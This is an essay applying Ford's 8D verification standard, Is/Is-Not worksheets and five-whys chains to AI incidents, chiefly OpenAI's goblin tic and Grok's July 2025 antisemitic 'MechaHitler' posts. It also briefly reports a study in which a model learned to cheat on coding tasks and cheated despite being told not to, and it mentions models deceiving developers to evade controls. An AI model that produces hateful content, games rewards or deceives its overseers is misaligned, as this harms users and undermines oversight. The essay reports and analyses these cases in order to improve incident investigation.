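# When the cause of an AI model failure is proved: Ford's 8D verification standard applied to AI incident reports

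## What Ford's 8D method asks for and what an AI incident report is

Eight Disciplines problem solving, or 8D, is a procedure for finding out why a product fails, stopping the failure and keeping it from coming back. Ford Motor Company developed it in the 1980s, and manufacturers well beyond the car industry now use it. Its most demanding rule is that a team must verify that the cause it picked produced the failure, rather than accept a cause because it sounds right.

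Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty. When a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives dangerous advice or deletes a customer's files, the developer may publish an explanation, such as a badly worded instruction or a reward that favoured the wrong answers. Such explanations are easy to produce but hard to check. Ford's rule can be used to judge them, although it comes from manufacturing and only partly fits trained models.

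### Where the method came from

Ford first published its *Team Oriented Problem Solving* manual in 1987, according to AllAboutLean's *The History of the Eight Disciplines Problem Solving (8D)*. G. Ringger Consulting's *The 8D Discipline to Effective Problem Solving* (2014), training slides for aviation suppliers, says the method was developed in Ford's powertrain organisation out of frustration that the same problems recurred year after year. TWI's *What is TOPS 8D?* credits the original approach to Kepner-Tregoe, a management consultancy, and AllAboutLean's history suggests that Ford may also have drawn on MIL-STD-1520C, a US military standard for suppliers' handling of defective material.

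The manual evolved into 8D during the 1990s. A preparatory step, D0, and the concept of an escape point came later. D0 brought the number of steps to nine. The escape point is the check closest to where the problem arose that should have caught it but did not. Ford now calls the method Global 8D, or G8D.

Ford's own summary of the steps sits in a regulator's file. Answering questions from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about engines that had failed on the road, Ford (2024) described the disciplines in roughly these terms:

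- D0, prepare: decide whether the symptom calls for an 8D, and take emergency action if customers need protection now.
- D1, establish the team: bring together a few people with knowledge of the product or process, and with the time, authority and skill to act.
- D2, describe the problem: state what is wrong with what, and put figures on what, where, when and how big the problem is and is not.
- D3, contain: shield customers from the effects until a permanent solution exists.
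- D4, define and verify the root cause and the escape point.
- D5, choose a permanent corrective action and verify that it will work without causing new trouble.
- D6, implement that action, tighten the control at the escape point, and validate the results.
- D7, prevent recurrence: change the policies, practices and procedures behind the problem.
- D8, recognise the team and pass on what it learned.

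Teams usually record the D2 facts in an Is/Is-Not worksheet, a table that compares the problem with similar cases where it could have occurred but did not. The method requires proof in D4.

### Selecting a cause and verifying it

D4 has two parts. Ford asks the team to identify alternative causes and select "the one that best explains the problem", and then to verify "that the selected root cause is the actual root cause". The separate verification step implies that the best explanation may still be wrong.

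The team needs to verify the cause it selects because selection only compares candidate causes with one another, and the list may not include the real cause. Two candidates may also explain the known facts equally well, and the team is then likely to favor the one that is more familiar or cheaper to fix. Since the team composes its explanations after seeing the facts, a good fit is easy to achieve. Selection therefore shows only that a cause is plausible. To verify it, the team has to run a test that would fail if the cause were wrong. Passing such a test proves the cause in the engineering sense.

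The engine case behind Ford's letter shows that a company can name a root cause before the cause is settled. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the notice that opened the investigation, reports that at a meeting on June 7, 2022, Ford identified the root cause as the valve "keepers", small locking pieces that hold a spring's retainer on the valve stem. When the keepers let go, the spring detaches, the valve and piston collide, and the engine can lock up. Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-635* (2024), which covers 90,736 vehicles, instead attributes the failure to the intake valves themselves, which may have grinding burn and excessive hardness at the third keeper groove, one of the notches in which the keepers sit.

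In between, Ford and its supplier ran an 8D on valves that had broken in customers' engines. Ford told the regulator, NHTSA, that the fractured valves had rehardened material, a brittle form of steel called white martensite, at that same groove. According to NHTSA, overheating during machining can leave the valve brittle, so that it fractures at the groove and the loose part strikes the piston.

A mechanic looking at a ruined engine with a detached spring could give either explanation, and it took an examination of the metal to find something the keeper explanation could not account for. Neither the opening notice nor the recall report gives Ford's reason for the change, so the case does not show a verification test overturning a favourite theory. It does show that a manufacturer with a formal method and access to the broken parts gave a regulator one root cause and later another. NHTSA's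 *EA23002 Close Resume* gives the cause of the engine failures as "intake valve fracture", which is correct but does not explain why the valves fractured.

### Passive and active verification

Quality-One's *8D Problem Solving Checklist* (2016), a consultancy's form for auditing 8D work, separates selecting a cause from verifying it, much as Ford does. One item under D4 is whether the most likely cause accounts for all the facts gathered at D2, and another is whether the team verified the root cause "passively and actively". The checklist does not define the two words, but in practice passive verification means checking that the candidate cause explains every recorded fact, both where the problem occurs and where it does not. Active verification means introducing and removing the candidate cause and observing the failure appear and disappear. Quality-One's *8D*, an overview of the method,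 defines a root cause as something one can turn on or off at will, which makes the active test part of the definition.

The valve case shows why the passive check alone leaves room for doubt. According to NHTSA, a design change in October 2021 introduced a valve alloy less prone to overheating during grinding. The recalled vehicles all date from May to October 2021. The end of that range fits the overheating explanation very well, but it would fit any other change at the engine plant that autumn equally well. Ford also already had the valve explanation when it used supplier and plant records to list the affected vehicles, so the dates are hardly an independent check on it. Grinding some valves too hot on purpose, grinding others correctly, and running both sets to failure would separate the explanations, which the dates cannot do.

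In Ford's G8D text, verification comes before the team commits to a corrective action, and validation comes afterwards, from results in use. At D5 the team verifies that the action *will* succeed, and at D6 it validates that the action *is* effective. Quality-One follows the same order, verifying a containment measure before implementation and listing validation as a separate item. Ford's usage is not perfectly consistent. Its letter also describes the 6-Panel process, which Ford had used earlier in the same investigation, and there the team tests hypotheses "to validate the root causes". Within 8D, however, the team must verify a root cause before it chooses the remedy. A company that changes something and sees the complaints stop has validated a fix, but it may still be wrong about the cause, since a fix can work for reasons that its designers did not have in mind.

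### Where the cause of a model failure can lie

An engine failure can begin in the steel, at the grinding machine or on the assembly line, so an investigator needs to know how the engine was made to know where to look. An investigator of a language model's failure likewise needs to know how the model was made.

Production starts with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores its attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights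 to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After release, the weights normally stay the same until the developer ships a new version. The company that deploys the model adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The company also adds search tools, filters, permissions to run code or send mail, and the servers that run the whole system.

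Suppose a shop's chatbot starts promising refunds that the shop does not give. Each stage has a possible cause.

| Level | Candidate cause of the false promise |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining data | Most shops in the training text give refunds, so the model expects this one to |
| Fine-tuning examples | The sample answers came from a support desk with a generous policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Graders gave higher scores to replies that pleased the customer |
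| System prompt | A new line tells the model to resolve every complaint |
| Surrounding software | The search tool returns last year's refund policy |

All five sound reasonable, and a report that named any one of them would probably satisfy most readers, but some are much harder to test than others. An engineer can delete a line from the system prompt and rerun the conversation within minutes. To test a training-level cause, meaning one in the training data, rewards or procedure, the developer may have to train a model again. Between these two levels, researchers can also examine learned representations, which are patterns of internal activity that training produces. These patterns stand for a concept or disposition and affect the output, and researchers can sometimes find and alter them directly.

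More than one row can be true at once. The new line in the system prompt might produce false promises only in a model whose graders had rewarded it for pleasing people. Deleting the line would stop the promises, and so might retraining with different rewards. Which of the two counts as the root cause depends partly on whether the investigator wants to prevent this chatbot's promises or the same behavior in every other product built on the model.

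Published schemes classify causes in similar ways. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises a scheme by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. The scheme includes system factors such as training data and learning methods, contextual factors such as tool access or hostile instructions planted in the prompt, and cognitive errors such as misinterpreting a request. Cognitive errors fit a little awkwardly with the other two categories, because "the model misread the request" describes the failure in more detail, and a team at D4 would still want to know what caused the misreading.

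### AI incidents and incident reports

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in broader definitions, nearly caused it. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions in use and found that their breadth varies a good deal. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act defines a still narrower category, the "serious incident". SB 53, California's law on frontier models, includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anybody, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises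 catastrophic risk. The broad definition is more useful for studying causes, since investigators can test the cause of a near miss as well as the cause of actual harm.

An incident report is a written account of such an event. It may be a developer's own post-mortem, an entry in a public database, an outside researcher's reconstruction or a legally required notification. These documents serve different purposes, and Sidhu and colleagues see no consensus on whether a report should contain enough for a causal analysis or only flag an event for someone else to investigate. An 8D report must include a causal analysis, because D4 is a required step.

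Some existing tools for AI incidents distinguish guessed causes from established ones. In Pittaras and McGregor's classification scheme, whoever labels an incident with a technical cause also marks that label "known" or "potential". Other tools only produce guesses. Mylius, for example, used language models to infer causes from the text of incident reports and arranged them in fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. In Ford's terms, these are candidate causes that still have to be verified.

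The two kinds of report also tend to start from different material. G. Ringger Consulting recommends 8D above all for chronic, recurring problems, where a team has many failed parts and many good ones. An AI incident may reach investigators as a single conversation, or as thousands of conversations that may or may not have gone wrong for the same reason. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeat occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. In a database this affects only record-keeping, but a team that wants to test a cause has to settle it first, because the team can check a candidate cause against the facts only after deciding which failures belong to the problem.

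## The Is/Is-Not worksheet: testing a cause against the facts

A team fills in the Is/Is-Not worksheet at D2 and returns to it at D4 for passive verification. This check takes little effort because the team only compares explanations with facts it already has. It works best when the team wrote down the facts before anyone favoured an explanation.

Kepner-Tregoe, the consultancy that TWI credits with the original approach, says it introduced the Is/Is-Not comparison in 1958. Its founders, Charles Kepner and Benjamin Tregoe, were social scientists who had studied how managers solve problems and what the skilled ones did differently. Kepner and Tregoe (1997) teach the procedure in *The New Rational Manager* using the example of a leaking oil filter at a client's food plant.

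### From a leak to a probable cause

The plant had five filters for corn and soybean oil in one building, and Number One began to leak. The foreman suspected vibration from a nearby pump, which had loosened the valves once before. Someone else suspected that new maintenance workers were closing the cleanout hatch without a torque wrench. A mechanic changed the hatch's gasket as a precaution, but the leak continued. Days later, after an operator had slipped on the oil and hurt his back, somebody asked why this gasket had square corners when the other four filters had rounded ones. It came from a new supplier who charged ten cents less, and it was the wrong type for the filter. The mechanic had replaced one bad gasket with an identical one, so his test had seemed to rule out the actual cause.

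The plant found the answer by accident, and Kepner and Tregoe applied their method to the case afterwards. The case therefore illustrates the method but does not test it.

The team begins with a problem statement that names one object and one defect whose cause nobody yet knows. If everyone knows that oil is on the floor because a filter is leaking, the statement should be "Number One Filter leaking oil" rather than "Oil on the floor," because only the leak is still unexplained.

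The team then describes the problem in four rows. The *what* row identifies the object and the defect. *Where* covers the object's location and the defect's position on it. *When* covers the date of the first failure, any pattern since, and the point in the object's life or working cycle when the failure appears. *How big*, which Kepner and Tregoe call extent, covers the number of objects affected, the size of the defect and its trend.

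Next to each fact in the Is column, the team writes the closest comparison that could have shown the problem but did not. For example, Filter One leaks, but Filters Two to Five do not. The oil comes out at the cleanout hatch of Filter One, while the other four hatches stay dry. The leak began three days ago and not earlier. It starts as soon as oil enters the filter, not later in the shift, and the filter loses a steady five to ten gallons a shift.

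Once both columns are full, the team lists the differences, meaning whatever is peculiar to the Is side of a row, and then looks for changes in or around each one. This order saves work because most of the many changes a plant makes in six months affect all five filters or none. Filter One differs from the others in being nearest the pump, which had been true for years, and in having a square-cornered gasket, which was new. Kepner-Tregoe (2024) adds that each change on the list should be a fact and not an inference, which keeps people from recording a theory as an observation.

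The team now tests each candidate cause with a question from Kepner-Tregoe's process cards (2025): if this is the cause, "how does it explain both the IS and the IS NOT?" Vibration explains why Filter One leaks and its neighbours do not, but not why the oil comes from the hatch, when vibration had previously affected the valves, or why the leak began three days ago. Careless workers might explain the timing, but the same people close all five hatches. An extra assumption can make a candidate fit the facts, for instance that the workers skip the wrench only in the dark corner where Filter One stands. Kepner and Tregoe therefore have the team compare how many such assumptions each candidate needs and how reasonable they are, and the gasket needs none.

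That makes the gasket the most probable cause. Kepner and Tregoe treat confirmation as a separate step that brings in new information. The team could swap gaskets between Filter One and a dry filter, or refit the old type and see whether the leak stops.

The logic behind the worksheet is the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic* in 1843. The method compares a case in which something happens with one in which it doesn't. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, and that circumstance is present only where the thing happens, it is the cause or an indispensable part of the cause. Two filters of the same design in the same building come close to meeting this condition. Most pairs of cases differ in several ways, so the worksheet uses a series of imperfect comparisons, one in each row. A wrong candidate that fits one row will often fail on the next.

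### A worksheet for OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit in its language models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody at OpenAI found this especially alarming.

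A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time the analysts found a connection with the personality setting, with which users choose ChatGPT's tone. One of the choices was "Nerdy". Its system prompt told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to treat the world as a strange place worth enjoying. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. The two percentages give the relative rate:

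(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy response was thus about 78 times as rich in goblins as any other response.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Finally, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

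OpenAI's findings fill most of a worksheet, although OpenAI does not mention 8D. The problem statement might be "OpenAI's models mention goblins more and more often".

| Row | Is | Is Not | Difference or change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What | "Goblin" and "gremlin", and later raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons | "Frog", which the models mostly used for good reason | The tic words turn up in metaphors that the subject does not call for |
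| Where, in use | Nerdy responses: 2.5% of the total, 66.7% of goblin mentions | The other 97.5% of responses, at anything near that rate | Nerdy has its own system prompt, and its own reward, which favoured creature words in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| Where, in training | Samples with the Nerdy prompt and samples without it | Only samples with the Nerdy prompt | OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only alongside the Nerdy prompt |
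| When, first | Clearly after the GPT-5.1 launch in November 2025 | At that rate under the previous model | A new model, while the Nerdy setting already existed |
| When, since | Bigger rise with GPT-5.4, drop in mid-March 2026, new rise with GPT-5.5 | A lasting drop after Nerdy had gone | OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March; GPT-5.5 never launched with it, but its fine-tuning data contained many goblins |
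| How big | "Goblin" up 175%, "gremlin" up 52% after GPT-5.1 | Both words up by the same amount | None that OpenAI reports |

One candidate cause is that goblins had become fashionable on the internet and the models picked up the fashion from their training text. OpenAI rejects this because a broad trend should have spread the word fairly evenly across ChatGPT, and a factor of 78 is far from even. That argument works against a uniform trend, but less well against a trend within one style of writing. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post by a writer on language, points out that users of the social networks Tumblr and Reddit jokingly call themselves goblins, and that OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on both sites. If the model had learned that playful people talk this way, a prompt asking for playfulness would make it mention goblins more often,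 and the mentions would cluster under Nerdy, as OpenAI observed.

The Ace Linguist blogger's own chats with ChatGPT contain "gremlin" from November 23, 2024 and "goblin" from March 27, 2025, well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before it noticed. These early uses are hard to explain in any account that begins with GPT-5.1, and they show why the wording of the problem statement matters. Social media text is a good candidate if the problem is that the models mention goblins at all, but it does not easily explain why mentions kept rising. The training row is the difficulty, because the words became more frequent during reinforcement learning, after the model had finished learning from web text. Social media text could still have caused the first mentions, since reinforcement learning can reward a word only after the model has used it.

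The Nerdy prompt alone explains the facts less well. It fits the clustering, and OpenAI says it partly explains the quirk. But a third of all goblin mentions came from responses without it, and the words grew more frequent in training samples that did not contain it. GPT-5.5 then showed another increase, although it never launched with the personality. The timing is also evidence against the prompt, because VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* lists "nerdy" among the settings that did not change when GPT-5.1 arrived. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since OpenAI could have reworded the instructions behind an unchanged menu entry, but the prompt alone can explain the facts only with that assumption and several others.

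The *where* row is enough to rule out the long instructions that Codex and similar tools add to a conversation as the main cause, because OpenAI's counts come from ordinary ChatGPT traffic and go back to November. Some people suspected these instructions after a line forbidding talk of goblins turned up in Codex, and Ace Linguist quotes press speculation to that effect.

OpenAI attributes the goblins to both the reward and the reuse of outputs. The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, which made the habit stronger and more general. This explanation covers the clustering, the rise outside Nerdy and, through the reused outputs, the goblins in GPT-5.5. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with the two words. No other single candidate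 in the worksheet covers as many rows.

### A rival that the worksheet does not eliminate

The investigation found that use of "goblin" rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is consistent with more than one cause. A language model picks each piece of text by giving every option a score and turning the scores into probabilities. If training adds the same amount to the score of "goblin" in every context, the odds of the word grow by the same factor everywhere, however common it was before. Equal relative growth would therefore be expected if something had raised the word's score in all contexts. A reward that OpenAI applied only under the Nerdy prompt could have done that, if its effect spread to other contexts. A reward that favoured a chummy tone in ordinary conversations could also have done it, and users had complained about that tone in GPT-5.1.

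The audit gives some reason to prefer OpenAI's version. The company says the Nerdy reward stood out immediately, which implies that the other rewards it examined did not favour creatures as strongly. The rival explanation requires assuming that several weaker preferences added up, or that the audit missed one. Kepner and Tregoe prefer the cause that needs the fewest assumptions, which here is the Nerdy reward. But OpenAI's post gives no figures for the other rewards, so an outsider cannot tell how strongly the audit supports that choice.

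The 76.2% figure alone doesn't show whether the reward favoured goblins or playfulness in general. OpenAI compared answers to the same task, which is a good Is/Is-Not pair, but two answers to one task differ in many words. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, so a reward for playfulness would favour it even without the goblin. Replacing the goblin with another image, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged and scoring it again could separate the two explanations. OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for assigning blame, since the reward would have multiplied goblins either way, but it matters for prevention. If the reward favours whimsy in general, other whimsical words could become overused after the goblins are removed, and OpenAI did find a number of other creatures when it looked.

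*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on the claim that the habit spread from one personality to the rest. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins and varied the system prompt used with the examples. When they trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, and the share of answers with a goblin was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under the others. When they trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. One model then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, and a second model did so in 60.1% and 50.5%.

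In a further experiment, they first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under a different prompt. Goblin mentions outside that prompt reached 68.0%, compared with 0.4% when they skipped the first stage. The first stage alone produced 46.4%, so the second added more than 20 points, whereas without the first it had added almost nothing.

These results make the first step in OpenAI's account look less automatic than its post implies, and the later step more plausible. A goblin habit that a model learns only in a nerdy role may well stay in that role. Once goblin-filled answers enter the general fine-tuning data, the model learns the habit outside the role, and it spreads. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples, while OpenAI's models learned it from a reward. Habits learned from rewards can certainly spread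 beyond the training prompt, too. In the same paper, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning under a programmer's prompt. It then cheated in 53.6% of cases under a prompt that told it not to, slightly more often than under its training prompt.

### What OpenAI verified, and what the fix can show

Parts of OpenAI's account are solid. OpenAI directly measured the concentration of goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality, measured the reward's preference, and found the words in the fine-tuning data. Its one piece of active evidence is the drop in goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it attributes to retiring Nerdy in mid-March 2026. If Nerdy supplied two-thirds of the mentions, retiring it should have cut them by about two-thirds, a prediction that could have failed. But OpenAI withdrew only the prompt, and the model's weights still carried whatever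 the reward had taught them. The drop therefore confirms that the prompt elicited goblin mentions, but it doesn't establish what trained the model to produce them.

The most important claim for prevention is that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere. OpenAI states this as fact in the post's opening, where it says that it over-rewarded creature metaphors and that the goblins spread from there. When it presents the evidence, it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The second wording is the accurate one, because OpenAI reports no training run with that reward removed and everything else kept the same. That test would distinguish its explanation from a general push towards chumminess. OpenAI calls the reward the root cause, but in the worksheet's terms it is a most probable cause with a good deal of support.

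Kepner and Tregoe allow for cases in which nobody can confirm a cause directly. If a rocket booster explodes and destroys the evidence, investigators can only check whether the assumptions behind their explanation hold. OpenAI could have tested its explanation directly, because it still had the models, the data and the reward. A run on a smaller model would have been informative, if not conclusive. The company may reasonably have decided that explaining a harmless tic was not worth the computing time, but the same standard of evidence would be weak for a model that had learned to deceive people.

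OpenAI's permanent fix removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. This is probably good engineering, but it is nearly useless as evidence about the cause, because a model fine-tuned on data without goblins should mention them less often whatever the original source was. Kepner and Tregoe note that if a problem comes back after a team has combined several fixes, the team may have to repeat all of them because it never learned which one worked.

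GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the reward, so it did not include the fix. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and the company added a line to the instructions that Codex gives the model. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found the line after the release. In Ford's terms, the line is containment, a D3 measure. OpenAI also published a command that removes the line, without changing the model, for users who want the goblins.

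### Survivors and missing comparisons

Eliminating the other candidates does not prove the one that remains, and the goblin case is more complicated than the oil filter case. The plant had one bad gasket, but the model's habit probably needed several things at once: web text that supplied the word, a prompt that encouraged it, a reward that made it more frequent, and fine-tuning data that spread it to ordinary conversation. The web text and the prompt each fail the worksheet as the sole cause, but both may still have been necessary. Kepner and Tregoe note that two changes together can produce a failure that neither would produce alone, so a team that rules out a candidate should record whether it ruled out the factor entirely or only as the sole cause.

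A model's Is-Not column also depends on what its developer logged. In the filter house, anyone could inspect the other four gaskets. OpenAI could compare Nerdy with the other personalities because it had recorded the personality setting alongside each response, and it had a count for November because one researcher happened to ask for a count of two odd words. Ace Linguist, with only a personal chat history, could not establish which model had produced the first goblin because the old conversation would no longer load.

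*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong from shortly before OpenAI's account, looked for the cause without access to the useful comparison. The author asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each with no system prompt and ten times each with the Codex prompt that forbids goblins. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. A question about fantasy and adventure, without the Codex prompt, produced two goblin mentions in fifty answers. The author concluded that the evidence went against a cause in the models' training and leaned slightly towards a quirk of coding personas. This was a sensible reading of the data, but neither condition included the Nerdy personality, where most of the goblins had appeared, and questions that call for a one-word answer leave little room for metaphor.

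Kepner-Tregoe lists an Is-Not column with too few entries among the most common mistakes with the method. In a factory, this is mostly carelessness. With a language model, the comparison may never have existed. For example, there was no ready-made version of GPT-5.4 without the Nerdy reward to inspect. Containment can also spoil comparisons that do exist, which is why Quality-One's D2 checklist includes whether the team has considered how its emergency action affected the data. Anyone who counts goblins in Codex after the release is measuring GPT-5.5 together with an instruction not to mention them. And if a model has behaved badly since its first day, there is no earlier good version to enter in the *when* row.

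## Five-whys chains: proving each link

In the oil filter case, the worksheet traces the leak only as far as the square-cornered gasket. To prevent more leaks, the plant also has to know why it bought the wrong gasket and why nobody noticed when it arrived. Teams usually pursue such questions with five whys. They ask "why?" about the problem, then about each answer, until they reach a cause that seems deep enough that fixing it would keep the problem from coming back.

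The technique comes from Toyota. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind the company's production system, called it the basis of Toyota's scientific approach and held that five repetitions make both the problem and its solution clear. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, quotes Ohno and then argues that accident investigators should abandon the technique. One of Card's examples starts with a hospital patient who receives another patient's medicine:

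1. Why? Nobody checked the wristband.
2. Why? The wristband was missing.
3. Why? The ward's wristband printer was broken.
4. Why? A label had jammed.
5. Why? The printer was badly designed.

An 8D team normally needs two chains, because D4 requires an escape point as well as a root cause. The occurrence chain traces why the failure arose, and the escape chain traces why the nearest check didn't catch it. In the hospital case, the escape chain might start from the nurse's failure to ask the patient's name and could lead to staffing or training, which a better printer would not improve.

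### What a chain of five is worth

Each "because" in a five-whys chain is a separate causal claim, so the team has to establish that both events happened and that one caused the other. For example, a team might conclude that a patient had no wristband because the printer was broken. Even if the wristband was missing and the printer was broken, the patient may have pulled the wristband off. The team could check whether other patients admitted while the printer was down also lacked wristbands.

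Suppose that each of the five links is 90% likely to be right, and that the links are independent, so that learning about one tells the team nothing about the others. The chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A chain of five links is about 59% likely to be right if the links are independent and each is 90% likely, or if each is 90% likely given that all the links above it are right. If 90% is instead each link's overall chance and the links may depend on each other, the chance for the whole chain can be anywhere from 50%, if no two links are ever wrong together, to 90%, if all five are always wrong together. For the whole chain to be 90% likely, each of five independent links has to be about 98% likely.

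Doubt also accumulates toward the fifth link, where the method applies the remedy, because that link depends on all the others. If each link is 90% likely, the first three together are 73% likely and all five are 59% likely. Proving one link beyond doubt raises the likelihood of the whole chain only to 66%.

### Card's objections and the usual replies

In a well-known teaching example of five whys, the remedy worked although most of the causal chain was false. The example says that harsh cleaning chemicals were damaging the Washington Monument. The cleaners needed them for pigeon droppings, the pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders came for the midges, and the midges came because the lights went on early, so the solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. Card reports that the building was actually the Lincoln Memorial, the damage came from water, and pigeons played no part. The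 midges made the mess themselves by flying into the walls. Lighting the memorial later cut their numbers by about 85%, but tourists complained that they couldn't take their photographs, and the lights went back on at the old time.

Card's main objection is that a chain follows only one of the many paths through a problem. Another team could start from two patients with similar names in the same room, go on to a shortage of nurses during a norovirus outbreak, and end at a culture of "just get the job done". A third could follow the printer but ask why the hospital bought it, and end at the belief that printers don't affect safety. All three chains are reasonable, so the result depends on who asks. Card's tree diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. With one or two chains, a team would identify less than 3% of these as root causes.

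The stopping point is also arbitrary, and the fifth answer is not necessarily the best place to intervene. A bar-code reader that blocks the medicine until someone scans the wristband acts on the first answer, and Card expects it to prevent more errors than a well-designed printer would.

Practitioners have replied to much of this, and Card reports some of their replies. Minoura, one of Ohno's successors at Toyota, warned against deducing the answers instead of going to look. Graban, a writer on lean manufacturing, treats five whys as one part of a much larger process, and Serrat points out that nobody has to stop at five. Many practitioners also let the chain branch wherever an answer has several causes, and stop at the deepest cause their organisation can change.

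Requiring evidence at each link is the best of these replies. If two teams have proved different chains, they have found different contributing causes and disagree only about which to fix. Branching answers the single-path objection, but a chain with enough branches is the tree diagram that Card recommends instead. The stopping rule is more doubtful, because what an organisation can change depends partly on what it is willing to pay for. An AI developer can change a prompt in minutes but may need months to change a model's training, so a team that follows the rule will tend to stop at the prompt.

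Card listed England's National Health Service among the promoters of five whys. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) still teaches the method, but only for a "very superficial review of a simple problem". It says five whys should not be used as a key technique for investigating patient safety incidents in complex systems.

### The Grok posts of July 2025

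On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that some of the posts followed a remark by a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

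xAI switched the bot off that afternoon and published an explanation on July 12, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. The company gave the root cause as "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added eleven deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired, to those the bot received. As a five-whys chain, xAI's account looks like this:

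| Why? | xAI's answer | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did Grok praise Hitler? | It went along with the posts in the thread and put engaging the user before its "core values" | Asserted |
| Why did it do that? | Three of the added instructions steered it that way | Tested, but xAI published no results |
| Why did it have those instructions? | The code update appended them | xAI's own investigation; the timing fits |
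| Why did the update append them? | It triggered an "unintended action" | Asserted, without details |
| Why could such an update go live? | None | None |

The second link has the strongest evidence. xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits"; an ablation removes a part to see what changes. It blamed an instruction telling Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", together with two from a list headed "Formatting", about reflecting the tone of a post and replying like a human. The result is more believable because it is slightly unexpected. Anyone guessing would probably have blamed two of the eleven instructions that xAI didn't name, one telling Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for unapologetically outspoken, and another telling it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

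However, xAI does not say whether it removed the instructions one at a time or in groups, how many posts it reran, or how often hateful replies appeared with and without each instruction. Readers therefore can't tell whether all three were necessary or whether any one would have been enough.

The first link is weaker, because removing instructions and counting bad replies shows that the instructions matter, but not how. If Grok was echoing the thread, hateful replies should cluster in threads that already contained hate. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references without prompting. Grok also introduced the hostility to Jews in the flood thread, where the troll had insulted dead children. xAI could have compared threads with and without extremist posts, but it published no such comparison.

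The second and third links also have a rival explanation. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's public system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported on July 9 that the behaviour appeared to stem from this change, and that xAI removed the line on Tuesday, the day of the outburst. xAI's July 12 explanation does not mention the line.

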